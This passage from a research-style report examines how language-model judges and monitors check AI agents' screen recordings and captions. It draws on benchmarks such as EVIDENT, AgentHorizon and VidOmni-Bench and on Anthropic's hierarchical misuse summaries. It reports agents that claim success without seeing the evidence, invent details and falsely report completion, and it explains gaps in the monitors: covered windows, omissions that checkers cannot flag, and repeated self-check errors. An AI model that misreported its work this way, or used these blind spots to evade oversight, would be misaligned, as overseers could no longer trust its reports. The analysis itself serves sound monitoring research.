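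The judge was therefore partly rewarding how much of the work was visible. Every sentence about the failed run could be true and relevant, and the account could still mislead, because success depends on the file's final state. Agents trained on such verdicts might learn to work through visible menus when a short program would do the job better, though nobody has tested that here.

Four cases, all taken from the judge's mistakes, can't show how strong the preference is. In many other tasks, the run with the richer narrative may also have been the better one. A researcher could measure the preference by adding true but irrelevant steps to the narratives of failed runs and counting how often the judge switched to choosing those runs.

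People can make the same mistake. One of the annotators who worked with Rosset and colleagues admitted to giving too much credit at first to runs that looked mostly correct. In one run, an agent searching for the cheapest used Porsche 911 set all the right filters but chose a car when the results showed a cheaper one. After the annotators read the automatic verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. The annotators may have simply deferred to the verifier in some cases, but the Porsche error was visible on the screen.

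The source of the text also matters. *Don't Read the Log* (2026), a study of agents that make videos, found that a log supporting the agent's work led open-weight judges to accept clips that lacked the required content. A text-only judge that also had a description written from the frames alone was much less affected, accepting 9% of the faulty clips with a supportive log and 6% without one. This is a reason to write accounts from the screens, without showing the writer the agent's own explanations.

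### Anthropic's two levels of summary

Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, which it uses to watch for misuse, has to detect harm that no single interaction reveals. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test, for example, or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Sumers and colleagues therefore summarise at two levels:

- An interaction summary condenses one prompt and the model's response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. It covers what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
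- A usage summary condenses up to hundreds of interaction summaries, typically all from one user. It describes the kinds of use and possible harms, cites representative interactions and assigns a level of harm that helps decide whether a person will look.

The instructions list known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

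The staff rated 96% of interaction summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. They had four options, and "Mostly", which allowed for minor deficiencies, counted as a pass. A wrong recipient might be minor to someone looking for spam but decisive for someone checking whether the agent had followed its instructions. Sumers and colleagues do not say how many summaries the staff rated, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. If the same rates applied to a user with 200 interactions, the usage summary would draw on about eight summaries that were not accurate enough and four that were not complete enough.

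For the second level, the team measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings against human judgements but published neither figure. They describe usage summaries as highly reliable in practice. Recall would be hard to interpret because reviewers opened the original interactions only after agreeing that a usage summary suggested misuse. They would therefore have missed any harmful account whose summary made it look harmless. Checking unflagged accounts would help, but Sumers and colleagues say that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale. They also withheld the exact prompt for the interaction summaries to make attacks on the system harder, which is a sensible precaution but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

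Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) confirms that the company was still using the method in August 2025, for both computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity, but gives no error rates. The validation figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a 2024 model, and may not apply to the models Anthropic uses now.

### How a changed recipient disappears

In an invented example, a shop owner asks an agent to email the payroll file to the accountant, Dana Reyes. The agent enters the right name, but when it clicks on the subject line, the email program's autocomplete replaces the name with Dana Reese, one of the shop's suppliers. The agent doesn't notice and sends the file.

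| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Screenshot after step 8 | "Dana Reyes" in the recipient field |
| Screenshot after step 9 | "Dana Reese" in the recipient field, cursor in the subject line |
| Account of step 9 | "The agent clicked on the subject line and the cursor appeared there." |
| Account of step 12 | "The agent clicked Send and a confirmation appeared." |
| Session summary | "The agent emailed the payroll file to the accountant, as requested." |
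| Summary of the month's sessions | "Routine bookkeeping and correspondence." |

The account of step 9 is true but omits the only change that mattered, which was to the recipient field. The two names look alike, and the VLM would predict that the click affects the subject line. An enlarged crop around the pointer might make the omission more likely by drawing attention to the subject line and cutting out the recipient field.

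The first false statement appears in the session summary. The step accounts all omit the recipient's name, so the model hallucinates one based on the owner's request. Someone who checked the summary against the step accounts would find no contradiction, and the last screenshot might show only the inbox.

Some systems keep a running summary of what the agent did. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a model updates the summary at each step from the previous summary and the screenshots before and after the latest action. If the summary is missing a name from an email when the email window closes, the model can't recover the name from the next pair of screenshots.

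As a precaution, the VLM could copy out the recipient, the attachment and any amounts word for word before the agent does something it can't undo. The recipient's name would then appear in the step account, but the VLM could still misread it, as the lost minus sign shows, and the session summary could still omit it. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges that can reopen any screenshot, lists whether a sensitive file went to the intended recipients among the details they may need to verify. A script like those of Wei and colleagues could avoid the problem of small text by reading the address from the sent message itself, but somebody would have to decide in advance to check the recipient.

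## Web agents judged by text extracted from their screens

When a user asks an agent to look something up on a website, the agent's final answer is a scene description of what the site shows. The user relies on that description instead of reading the site.

In an example from *EVIDENT*, a benchmark published in November 2026, an agent had to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. It answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition linked to stress and emotional exhaustion, and that the site offers resources for managing it. But the agent had only reached a page of search results with loosely related titles, such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and nothing on its screen stated what it reported. WebMD may well say something similar on another page, but the agent never opened one.

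### Task success, evidence success and grounded success

The benchmark has 220 tasks on live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people wrote a short list of evidence checks, which are the facts an agent must see on screen to justify an answer. In one task, a user wants Nike Dunk sneakers from eBay but trusts only listings with the site's authenticity badge. The agent must see the badge rather than infer it from the brand or price. To test whether the checks depended on who wrote them, the researchers asked two annotators to each write their own checks for 50 tasks. A third annotator judged the two lists equivalent for 48 of them.

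For each task t, a judge answers three questions, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- s(t): Does the final answer appear to complete the task?
- e(t): Do the agent's screenshots show all the required evidence?
- g(t): Does that evidence support all the core claims in the answer?

With N tasks, the three measures are:

Task success rate = Σ s(t) ÷ N

Evidence success rate = Σ s(t) · e(t) ÷ N

Grounded success rate = Σ s(t) · e(t) · g(t) ÷ N

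The WebMD answer looks useful, so s is 1. The agent never saw WebMD's information on burnout, so e is 0, and no screenshot supports the main claim, so g is 0. The answer raises the task success rate but not the other two rates. If the agent had opened the right article and then added a treatment that wasn't in the article, s and e would be 1 and g would be 0.

*EVIDENT* calls the first kind of result a "hallucinated success" and the second a "claim-ungrounded success". The first name is a little misleading because the label depends only on s and e. An agent that accurately describes a sofa bed but never verifies its size, when size is one of the checks, gets the label without inventing anything.

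### How many good-looking answers had support

The researchers tested six agents in May 2026, three of them built on commercial models. All six used the same browser software and had at most 50 steps per task, so the results may not match those of the companies' own products. The table shows combined results for the English and Korean tasks, calculated from the published rates.

| Share of 220 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
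|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared to succeed | 83.2% | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| Fully supported | 48.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| Saw the evidence but made claims beyond it | 21.8% | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Never saw all the required evidence | 12.7% | 29.1% | 11.4% |

A user who receives a plausible answer needs to know how often such answers have support, so the denominator here is apparent successes. Full support was missing for 76 of the Gemini agent's 183 apparent successes (42%), 57 of the GPT agent's 134 (43%), and 97 of the Claude agent's 167 (58%). By this measure the Gemini and GPT agents were about equally reliable, although the Gemini agent appeared to complete many more tasks.

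Three annotators reviewed 27 of the Gemini runs that the judge had labelled hallucinated successes, and all three agreed with the label in 25. The judge therefore rarely applied this label wrongly to Gemini's runs, but the review can't show how many hallucinated successes the judge missed. The larger group, in which Gemini's answer went beyond the evidence, had no separate review.

The rates also depend on the tasks. The researchers chose requests that don't closely match what a website shows. They also tried 45 tasks from another benchmark, Online Mind2Web, most of which name a particular destination or action. On these, the task success rate was 43.1% and the grounded success rate was 34.8%, so about four in five apparent successes had full support. The 42% for Gemini is probably too high for simple lookups.

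### The Claude and GPT agents by type of task

The benchmark has three types of task. In semantic tasks, the agent must match everyday words to a site's own labels, for example by looking for weather alerts when the user asks about a "storm warning board". Contextual tasks contain unstated requirements. For example, a user with a tiny apartment and a cousin who sometimes stays over needs something that works as a bed but doesn't fill the room. Visual tasks depend on cues other than text, such as the eBay badge.

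| Type of task | Agent | Appeared to succeed | Fully supported | Claims beyond the evidence | Required evidence not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic (77 tasks) | Claude | 77.9% | 48.1% | 7.8% | 22.1% |
| Semantic | GPT | 62.3% | 44.2% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Contextual (71) | Claude | 70.4% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 36.6% |
| Contextual | GPT | 50.7% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| Visual (72) | Claude | 79.2% | 30.6% | 19.4% | 29.2% |
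| Visual | GPT | 69.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 13.9% |

Someone who read only the answers would prefer the Claude agent for all three types of task. But on contextual tasks, it gave 11 fully supported answers, while the GPT agent gave 19. The Claude agent also gave plausible answers to 26 contextual tasks without having seen the required evidence, compared with 8 for the GPT agent.

The Claude agent often seems to have stopped looking too early. On Korean tasks, its apparent successes took an average of 18 steps when it had seen the evidence, and the published averages imply about 6 steps when it had not. The Gemini agent shows the opposite pattern, with about 17 steps when it had seen the evidence and 28 when it had not. Requiring a minimum number of browsing steps might therefore catch some of Claude's unsupported answers, but it would probably catch few of Gemini's.

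### Filling gaps from prior knowledge

In another task, a user with five years' experience in finance and no technical background wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate from Coursera, a site for online courses. The agent waited twice on the home page and then recommended the Google Data Analytics Professional Certificate without typing a search or opening a course page.

The home page showed a card for this certificate, so the agent had seen its name and provider. But the answer also described lessons on spreadsheets and SQL, explained why the course suited people from finance, and listed jobs it could lead to. None of this was on the screen. Most likely the model had learned about the certificate in training, and the name alone led it to write "SQL", just as "box" led to "van" in the shop example.

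Such details may be true, especially for a well-known course. Prior knowledge is much less reliable for things that change, such as prices or storm warnings. The answer doesn't show which details came from the card and which came from the model's memory.

Agents that read only text also make such errors, so poor vision can't explain all of them. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on moderation and customer-service cases in which the decisive evidence was on a page the agent had to find. The agents received the text of each page and no screenshots. Software compared the numbers, names and links in their explanations with the known facts and the pages they had visited. It flagged fabricated facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs. On the customer-service cases without hints, the rate ranged from 6.0% for Qwen-3 235B to 32.0% for GPT-5.1.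 Some of these may be false alarms, because an agent could correctly add two prices and report a total that doesn't appear on any page.

The agents' decisions were often better than their reasoning. On Reddit moderation cases without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% for its decisions and 28.0% for its reasoning. A supervisor who checked only the decisions would miss many faulty explanations.

People fill gaps in the same way. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators gave an agent credit for listing the services at some UPS parcel points because they sounded like normal UPS services. On rechecking the screenshots, the annotator found none of those services. A reader who shares the model's background knowledge may find its guesses convincing for the same reason the model produced them.

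Telling the Gemini agent not to use prior knowledge reduced its unsupported answers more than its supported ones. Its apparent successes fell from 183 to 139. Within that total, fully supported answers fell from 107 to 96, and plausible answers without full support fell from 76 to 43, so the fully supported share rose from 58% to 69%. *EVIDENT* concludes that prompts alone don't improve grounding, which is right by its own measure, because the grounded success rate fell. An operator who would rather have no answer than an unsupported one might still accept the loss of 11 fully supported answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt lost another 14 and did not raise the fully supported share any further.

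### Extract, map, verify

The judge in *EVIDENT* never receives the whole run as images. It works in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A VLM transcribes the visible text in each screenshot and lists visual cues such as icons, badges and the contents of photographs. It may not compare them with the agent's answer or decide whether the task succeeded.
2. **Map.** The judge, now working only from text, splits the answer into claims. It matches each claim and each evidence check to entries in the extracted list and quotes the relevant words.
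3. **Verify.** The judge decides whether those entries explicitly support the claim or satisfy the check. If its explanation needs a word like "likely" or "implies", the claim counts as unsupported.

The strict rule in the third step is meant to stop the judge from filling gaps itself, but it doesn't always work. In the Coursera case, one check required a course description or curriculum that mentioned data analytics. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, accepted the course title instead, and the researchers had to correct it.

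To validate the method, people sorted 126 runs into four outcomes: failure, hallucinated success, claim-ungrounded success and full success. The main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, chose the same outcome for 115 of them (91%). The researchers then changed only the judge's input, keeping the same judge and runs. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people.

| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
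|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from every screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus text from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

A written intermediate can therefore improve judgement, even though it contains less than the recording. The judge had text extracted from every screen at full size and could consider the whole run at once. Each of the image inputs lacked one of these advantages. Like the test of behaviour narratives, the experiment doesn't show that text is better than screenshots the judge can study in full.

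Rosset and colleagues' results also favour writing down the evidence first. An older judge, from the WebVoyager benchmark, receives up to 30 screenshots in one request. With GPT-4o, it passed 45% of the runs that people had failed in a set of 140 and 60% in a set of 106. Rosset and colleagues' verifier selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and notes what they show before it scores the run. Its false-pass rates on the two sets were 1% and 8%. Part of the improvement came from the verifier's newer model, GPT-5.2, since the WebVoyager judge's rates fell to 10% and 28% when it used the same model. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to the written evidence alone.

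Text loses its advantage when the judge can choose which images to look at. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier that can open individual screenshots and enlarge parts of them. They compared screenshots with the accessibility tree, the browser's own list of the text, buttons and links on a page, which is produced without a VLM. On runs from WebArena, a set of web tasks, the verifier was right 80.0% of the time with screenshots, 76.7% with the tree alone and 80.0% with both. With screenshots alone, it could settle 33% of the runs from the evidence it gathered, but adding the tree raised that share to 75%. For the remaining runs, it relied on a first impression.

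### A photograph the extractor left out

One task in *EVIDENT* asked for a piece of furniture from Chairish, an online furniture shop. The agent recommended a table and described its round top and slim legs, which the product photograph clearly showed. A human annotator labelled the run a full success. But the extraction step had left out the photograph's visual details, so the later steps had no evidence for the top or the legs. The verification step can overrule a poor match, but it can't return to the screenshot. Qwen, GPT and Gemini judges all got the run wrong.

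The extractor isn't given the answer's claims. This keeps it from reporting something just because the agent said it was there, but also leaves it with no indication that a detail such as a table's legs will matter. Rosset and colleagues' verifier checks each screenshot against a particular requirement, so it may be less likely to skip such a detail. But a question about slim legs could lead a model to report them even if they aren't there, as POPE's questions about absent objects did.

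The mapping step can also lose evidence. The verification step receives only the entries that the mapping step cited, so it cannot use any relevant entry that the mapping step left out.

Extraction can also add text that was not on the screen. Under the first step's prompt, when Korean product names come out slightly garbled, the model should write the most visually plausible text and note the uncertainty. This will usually recover the real word, but the model may also guess wrong, and the later steps treat its guess as what the screen showed.

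In another case, the three judges erred in different ways. The agent had looked at photographs of a recreation area and said that they showed a child playing in the sand. The human annotator decided that the agent had seen the required evidence but claimed more than the photographs showed. The Qwen judge accepted the claim. The GPT and Gemini judges had extracted only text, so they decided that the agent had never seen the evidence.

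Such errors are more common when the evidence is visual. The Qwen judge disagreed with people on 6 of 42 visual runs, compared with 2 of 42 semantic ones. Judge errors may therefore account for some of the agents' low scores on visual tasks, but they are unlikely to explain most of Gemini's gap on those tasks between apparent success (84.7%) and full support (38.9%).

Judges also disagree about how much evidence is enough, particularly when an agent reports that something is absent. One agent used the search box on the National Weather Service site and reported that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning. The human annotator and the GPT judge accepted this. The Qwen and Gemini judges marked it as a failure because the agent had not opened the city's alerts page. Rosset and colleagues accept a claim of absence if nothing on any of the pages suggests otherwise and the thing isn't commonly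 known to exist. They reject an answer about the best ice hockey team in a conference if the agent checked only one of its two divisions. By that standard, whether the weather answer is acceptable depends on whether the search results would have shown any active warning.

### Windows that covered the evidence

In the Chairish case, the recording contained the evidence but the extractor lost it. On a desktop computer, the screenshot may not contain the evidence at all. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on 181 office tasks on Windows computers. About 78% of the tasks involve more than one application. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, reads each run and decides whether the agent reached each of the task's checkpoints, such as having a particular file open or saved. There are about five checkpoints per task.

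Two annotators graded 100 of the tasks, with 518 checkpoints, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs closely. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 for checkpoints and 0.83 for final results. Li and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to what was visible on the screen:

- **False passes.** The history of actions suggested that a step had worked, but another window covered the part of the screen that would have shown whether it had.
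- **False failures.** The agent did reach the required state, but then minimised the window or switched to another one, so the screenshot no longer showed it.

They don't give the number of each. A better extractor would not help with either, because it can't transcribe text hidden behind a window. Taking more screenshots might catch a state that was visible for a moment, but checking a window that stays covered requires another source, such as the saved file.

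The benchmark also includes 12 impossible tasks, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, in which the agent should report failure. Gemini 3 Flash reported failure on none of them when it had only screenshots and on two when it also had the accessibility tree. Li and colleagues see a tendency towards hallucinated success in such results, but the scores alone don't establish it, because an agent that ran out of steps without claiming anything would also have failed. UiPath's agent, the product with the best score, reported failure on half of the impossible tasks, partly because it often declared possible tasks incomplete too.

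The false passes come from treating a record of what the agent tried to do as evidence of what happened. Sun and colleagues' verifier can use the agent's completion message, or a screenshot taken before an action, to decide where to look, but it must use a later screenshot, a file or a database entry to confirm that the action worked. In one test, an agent had to record a single video and reported that it was done. Two simpler judges accepted this, but the phone's media store contained three new clips. Across three test environments, the verifier rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. It could do so because it had access to the phone or computer after the run, which a monitor with only the screenshots does not have.

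## Checking a description by looking at the recording again

A monitor who still has the recording can have a model look at it again before anyone relies on the description. How many errors this catches depends on where the model looks and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the description. In published tests, checkers often find fewer than half of the false statements, and most checkers cannot report omissions.

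### Viewing a window again before citing it

OmniEye, the body-camera system that Keita and colleagues are building with police in Rochester, New York, requires a second look at the recording. It runs on the department's own computers and uses one open-weight model, Gemma 4 12B, throughout.

1. The software cuts each recording into 30-second windows that overlap by five seconds, and gives the model one frame per second plus the sound.
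2. For each window, the model writes a description and a transcript, fills in fields such as "weapon drawn", and gives an anomaly score from 0 to 1. It also picks a category: "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". A database stores the results.
3. When an officer asks a question, an agent searches the database for candidate windows.
4. The model views up to six of these windows again, this time with the question in its prompt.
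5. The agent drafts an answer with citations. The software deletes any citation of a window that the model did not view again for this question, along with any claim that depended on it.

In an example from Keita and colleagues, an officer asks whether anyone drew a firearm during a shift, and the search returns nine 30-second windows of footage. The model views six of them again and answers "yes" for four, "no" for one and "unsure" for one. The draft cites five windows, but the model never viewed one of those again, so that citation is removed and the officer receives four, each linked to its footage. These are enough to learn whether someone drew a gun, but may not be enough to learn how often, because three windows remain unchecked.

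The second look can pick up a detail that the stored description left out, because the model now has a specific question to answer and had none when it wrote the description. But Keita and colleagues go too far when they say that the rule makes an unsupported citation impossible. The rule guarantees that the model processed the window again, but the model can still cite the window as showing a gun when it doesn't.

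In the evaluation, the agent answered eight questions from a police review form for each of two recordings. All 16 answers came with citations and timestamps, but the paper does not report how many were true.

Most of the evaluation concerns the first look. The model processed 17,096 windows from a sample of Rochester recordings, and two annotators judged 500 of them without seeing its output. One annotator considered 278 windows worth reviewing and the other only 59, so there was no single right answer to compare the model with. The anomaly score was useful for sorting. The first annotator gave high priority to 60% of the 25 highest-scoring windows, compared with 18% of all 500.

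Filtering by category was much less safe. Of the 278 windows that the first annotator wanted reviewed, the model had labelled 147 as "Boring", including 42 of the 90 high-priority ones. Keita and colleagues therefore use the categories only to decide what to watch first.

This weakness also affects the agent's search, even though the search uses the categories only when it has nothing better. The agent tries the stored fields, then related words such as "holster", then the highest anomaly scores, all of which come from the same first look at the recording. If the model mistook a gun for a torch, the window may have no "weapon drawn" entry, no mention of a gun and a low score, so the agent would have no reason to view it again. A second look is therefore much more likely to correct an invented gun than to find a missing one.

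### When the same model makes the same mistake twice

Even an invented gun may survive, because Gemma does both the describing and the checking. Suppose a model examines 1,000 windows without a gun and reports one in 20 of them. The number of false reports that survive a second look is

surviving false reports = false reports × P(second look is wrong | first look was wrong)

If errors in the second look were independent of errors in the first and also occurred at a 2% rate, the second look would confirm 0.4 of the 20 false reports on average. If whatever misled the model the first time misled it again in 70% of cases, the second look would confirm 14, and each of those would now have a citation. Nobody has measured how often OmniEye repeats an error on a second look.

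The model may often repeat its error on the second look, because it has the same learned associations both times and anything that happened between two sampled frames is still missing. The wording of the question may also make the error more likely. OmniEye's prompt includes the question of whether a firearm is drawn "and by whom", and Khayatan and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when a question presupposes something absent. If the camera failed and the frames are black, the model may invent a scene both times, so operators also need the check for missing images.

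*VidOmni-Bench* has the best evidence on repeated mistakes. Five models described 500 videos, each between four seconds and 90 minutes long, and people labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect. Models then tried to find the incorrect sentences with access to the video. The table shows their F1 scores when checking their own captions, alone and with help from another model.

| Model that wrote the captions | Checks them alone | Checks them with a second model | Second model |
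|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 5.3% | 26.2% | InternVL3.5 38B |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 7.7% | 24.6% | Keye-VL 1.5 8B |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.9% | 25.1% | GPT-5 mini |

Gemini 3 Flash scored above 40% on captions by other models. Its score may have dropped on its own captions partly because only 24.1% of their sentences were wrong, the lowest share of the five models, and F1 tends to fall when there are fewer errors to find. That can't explain InternVL3.5's drop, because its captions had more errors than average (39.5%). It scored 7.7% on them, compared with 14.1% on all captions.

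Adding a second model helped in all three cases, most where self-checking was weakest. The combined check flags a sentence if either model flags it, so it finds at least as many errors as either model alone but also raises at least as many false alarms. Some of the gain may come from the second model alone, in which case an operator could skip the self-check.

Not every test finds this weakness. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 3 27B name the kind of hallucination, if any, in answers about photographs. Gemma was right about 54.3% of its own answers and between 45.9% and 57.4% of those from each of four other models. The comparison is rough because the models made different numbers and kinds of errors, but it suggests that some models may judge their own work about as accurately as they judge other models' work.

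An operator should still choose a checker from a different developer where possible, and give it different frames of the recording. Even then, the two models' errors won't be fully independent, because models from different companies are trained on similar pictures, and some are trained on labels that other models produced.

### Opening screenshots one by one or receiving them all

With a long recording, the checker also has to find the right moment. *AgentHorizon* (October 2026) tests this on recordings of people using computers. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded their screens while carrying out both. A recording is valid when paired with the instruction it was made for and invalid when paired with the other one. In one invalid run, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as requested.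 The work looks competent, so a judge has to notice the shape to recognise that the run is invalid.

The benchmark has 523 valid and 850 invalid runs, with a median length of 121 steps. Some judges received all the screenshots and actions in one request. Others worked as coding agents with tools, reading a written log of the actions and opening the screenshots they chose. The table shows results on the 528 hardest runs (227 valid and 301 invalid). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two middle columns, so guessing gives 50%.

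| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Invalid runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at once | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, all at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
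| GPT-5.4 mini, all at once | 85.9% | 47.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with tools | 67.4% | 71.1% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all at once | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with tools | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12.3 points and lowered Qwen's by 7.2. Qwen rejected slightly more invalid runs with tools, but its score fell because it also wrongly rejected 56 valid runs, up from 14 without tools. Of the eight models tested both ways, six rejected more invalid runs with tools, and all of those except GPT-5.5 also rejected more valid ones. For most models, then, tools seem to have increased the tendency to reject any run as much as the ability to tell valid runs from invalid ones.

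A monitor can miss invalid runs or flag valid ones, and these errors have very different consequences. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agent runs are invalid and the rates in the table apply. GPT-5.5 with tools would flag 45 of the invalid runs and 268 valid ones. Qwen without tools would flag 31 invalid runs and 59 valid ones. Someone guarding against leaked payroll files would probably choose GPT-5.5 and accept the extra work of checking more valid runs, while someone selecting successful runs to train a new agent might not. Real runs would give different numbers, because the table's rates come from deliberately difficult near misses.

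It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the tools. For judges that received everything at once, the researchers shrank the screenshots to 512 by 332 pixels and, for some models, including Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged them into mosaics of four. Judges with tools opened image files from disk, apparently at a higher resolution. GPT-5.5 may therefore have gained from sharper pictures as well as from choosing where to look, although Qwen did better with the mosaics.

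Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in the Codex harness and 77.2% in OpenCode. Qwen scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. Qwen's gap of about 20 points between Codex and OpenHands is larger than any difference between the two methods in the table. Missing and badly formatted answers also counted as errors, so the scores partly measure how well a model works with its harness.

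The choice of runs could also have hurt Qwen. The hardest runs are those that three open-weight models, all using tools, got wrong most often. One of the three was an older Qwen model. If Qwen 3.6 shares that model's weaknesses, this selection would lower its score with tools more than its score without them. On the 683 easier runs, Qwen lost only 2.4 points with tools (from 96.0% to 93.6%), while GPT-5.5 gained 8.2 (from 84.4% to 92.6%). So the evidence that tools help GPT-5.5 is stronger than the evidence that they hurt Qwen.

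Judges with tools opened surprisingly few screenshots. GPT-5.5 opened an average of 11.9 per run, Qwen opened 6.0, and Gemma 4 31B opened 1.0, the minimum set by the prompt. They relied on the action log to decide what to open, whereas the judge in *EVIDENT* receives text from every screenshot. In a separate test, a judge did poorly without the full set of screenshots. It reached a balanced accuracy of 57.7% with the instruction and the log but no screenshots. With the instruction and only the last screenshot, it scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing.

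Unrequested side effects were the hardest errors to identify. In one run, the person completed the requested work in a project-management app but posted the update to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Overall, GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 24.1% of 232 runs with a bad side effect, compared with 77.7% of 273 runs that failed at the main task. A judge got no credit for rejecting a run for the wrong reason, so it missed fewer side effects than these figures imply. It makes sense that side effects are hard to identify, since a judge can confirm every item in the instruction without having any reason to look for something nobody asked for.

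### Marking the wrong sentence or the wrong words

A checker that marks the unsupported sentence, or the exact words, shows the reader where to look for a mistake, which a verdict on a whole run or caption doesn't do. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (Nakada, Saito and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of marking on one-sentence captions of short videos. In a caption about "a man playing the drums in the school", for example, the checker should mark "man" if the drummer is a woman and "in the school" if the video doesn't show where she is.

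The paper's best checker, a version of VideoLLaMA3 trained for the task, was right about 82.9% of the tokens in 500 captions. The published figures imply that only about 21% of the tokens were hallucinated, so a checker that marked nothing would be right about 79% of the time. The trained model found 34.3% of the hallucinated tokens, up from 1.6% before training, and 68.6% of the tokens it marked were hallucinated. Every test caption contained at least one hallucination, so the test doesn't measure how often the checker would mark something in a fully correct caption. The models are also small and old.

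Newer and larger models do not find many more errors in long captions. In *VidOmni-Bench*, the best checker was Gemini 3 Flash with access to the sound. It found an average of 39.9% of a caption's incorrect sentences, and 54.7% of the sentences it flagged were incorrect. Its F1 was 41.7%, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 28.9% and Qwen3-VL 32B at 21.7%. All three scored below the 52% F1 that a checker would get by flagging every sentence in a caption with 35% of its sentences wrong, the average for the five captioning models. Precision and recall are more informative here than F1, since nobody would use a checker that flagged everything.

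*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to mark unsupported words in answers about still images, name the type of error and explain it. The larger one, HalluScope-8B, reached an average F1 of 57.6% on 2,000 answers, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 40.2% for GPT-5. A mark counted only if it overlapped the true error by at least half. But half of the answers concern geometry and other mathematics, where HalluScope-8B did best. On the two sets of ordinary images, it scored 43.7% and 45.3%, compared with 43.3% and 36.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, so its advantage for monitoring is smaller than the average suggests. HalluScope learned from labels written by Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of error, HalluScope may have learned to miss it too, so it would not be a fully independent check on Gemini's descriptions.

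In *VidOmni-Bench*, models had particular trouble with the order of events and with cause and effect, which are often the details that matter most in a dispute. Larger models improved mainly on things visible in a single frame, such as objects and their positions. Sampling more frames did not reliably help. Raising the sampling rate for Qwen3-VL 32B from one to ten frames per second increased its F1 from 16.2% to 23.1% on videos of people moving about but lowered it from 37.1% to 28.5% on crowd scenes.

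In still images, models catch errors about objects more often than errors about the relationships between them. In 3,079 image captions, GPT-5.5 located and correctly classified 84.4% of the object errors but only 31.5% of the relationship errors. HalluScope-8B did so for 90.7% and 59.8%. GPT-5.5 would probably catch an invented knife, but it could easily miss that the wrong person was described as holding a real one. Nakada and colleagues distinguish invented details from contradicted ones but do not report accuracy for each.

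Once a checker has marked the errors, the first model can be asked to rewrite its text. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,004 images. When they told Qwen3-VL-8B only that its answer was wrong and that it should try again, the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 54.2% to 64.4% after four rounds. With HalluScope's explanations of what was wrong, the share fell only to 52.9%. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B improved much more with explanations, from 33.3% to 20.5%. An operator who asks a model to look again without saying what is wrong could therefore make a description worse.

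### Why a sentence checker does not report a missing event

All three of these tests start from the text. *VidOmni-Bench*, for example, labels each sentence in a caption 0 if the video supports it and 1 if not. An event that the caption leaves out has no sentence to label. Mickus and colleagues state this limit for their own benchmark, which covers whether an answer is correct but not whether it is complete.

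As with CHAIR, a description can get a perfect score by saying very little, so a system tuned against such a checker may learn to leave things out.

A model that checked the shop clip might notice the hand on the door handle while looking for the van, but it couldn't report the omission, because HalluScope's instructions allow it to add only error tags to the text. A judge in *AgentHorizon* can notice when a step is missing, because the user's instruction specifies what the recording should contain. Most scene descriptions come without a list of expected content. *NOAH* could measure omissions only because people had already listed the events in each video.

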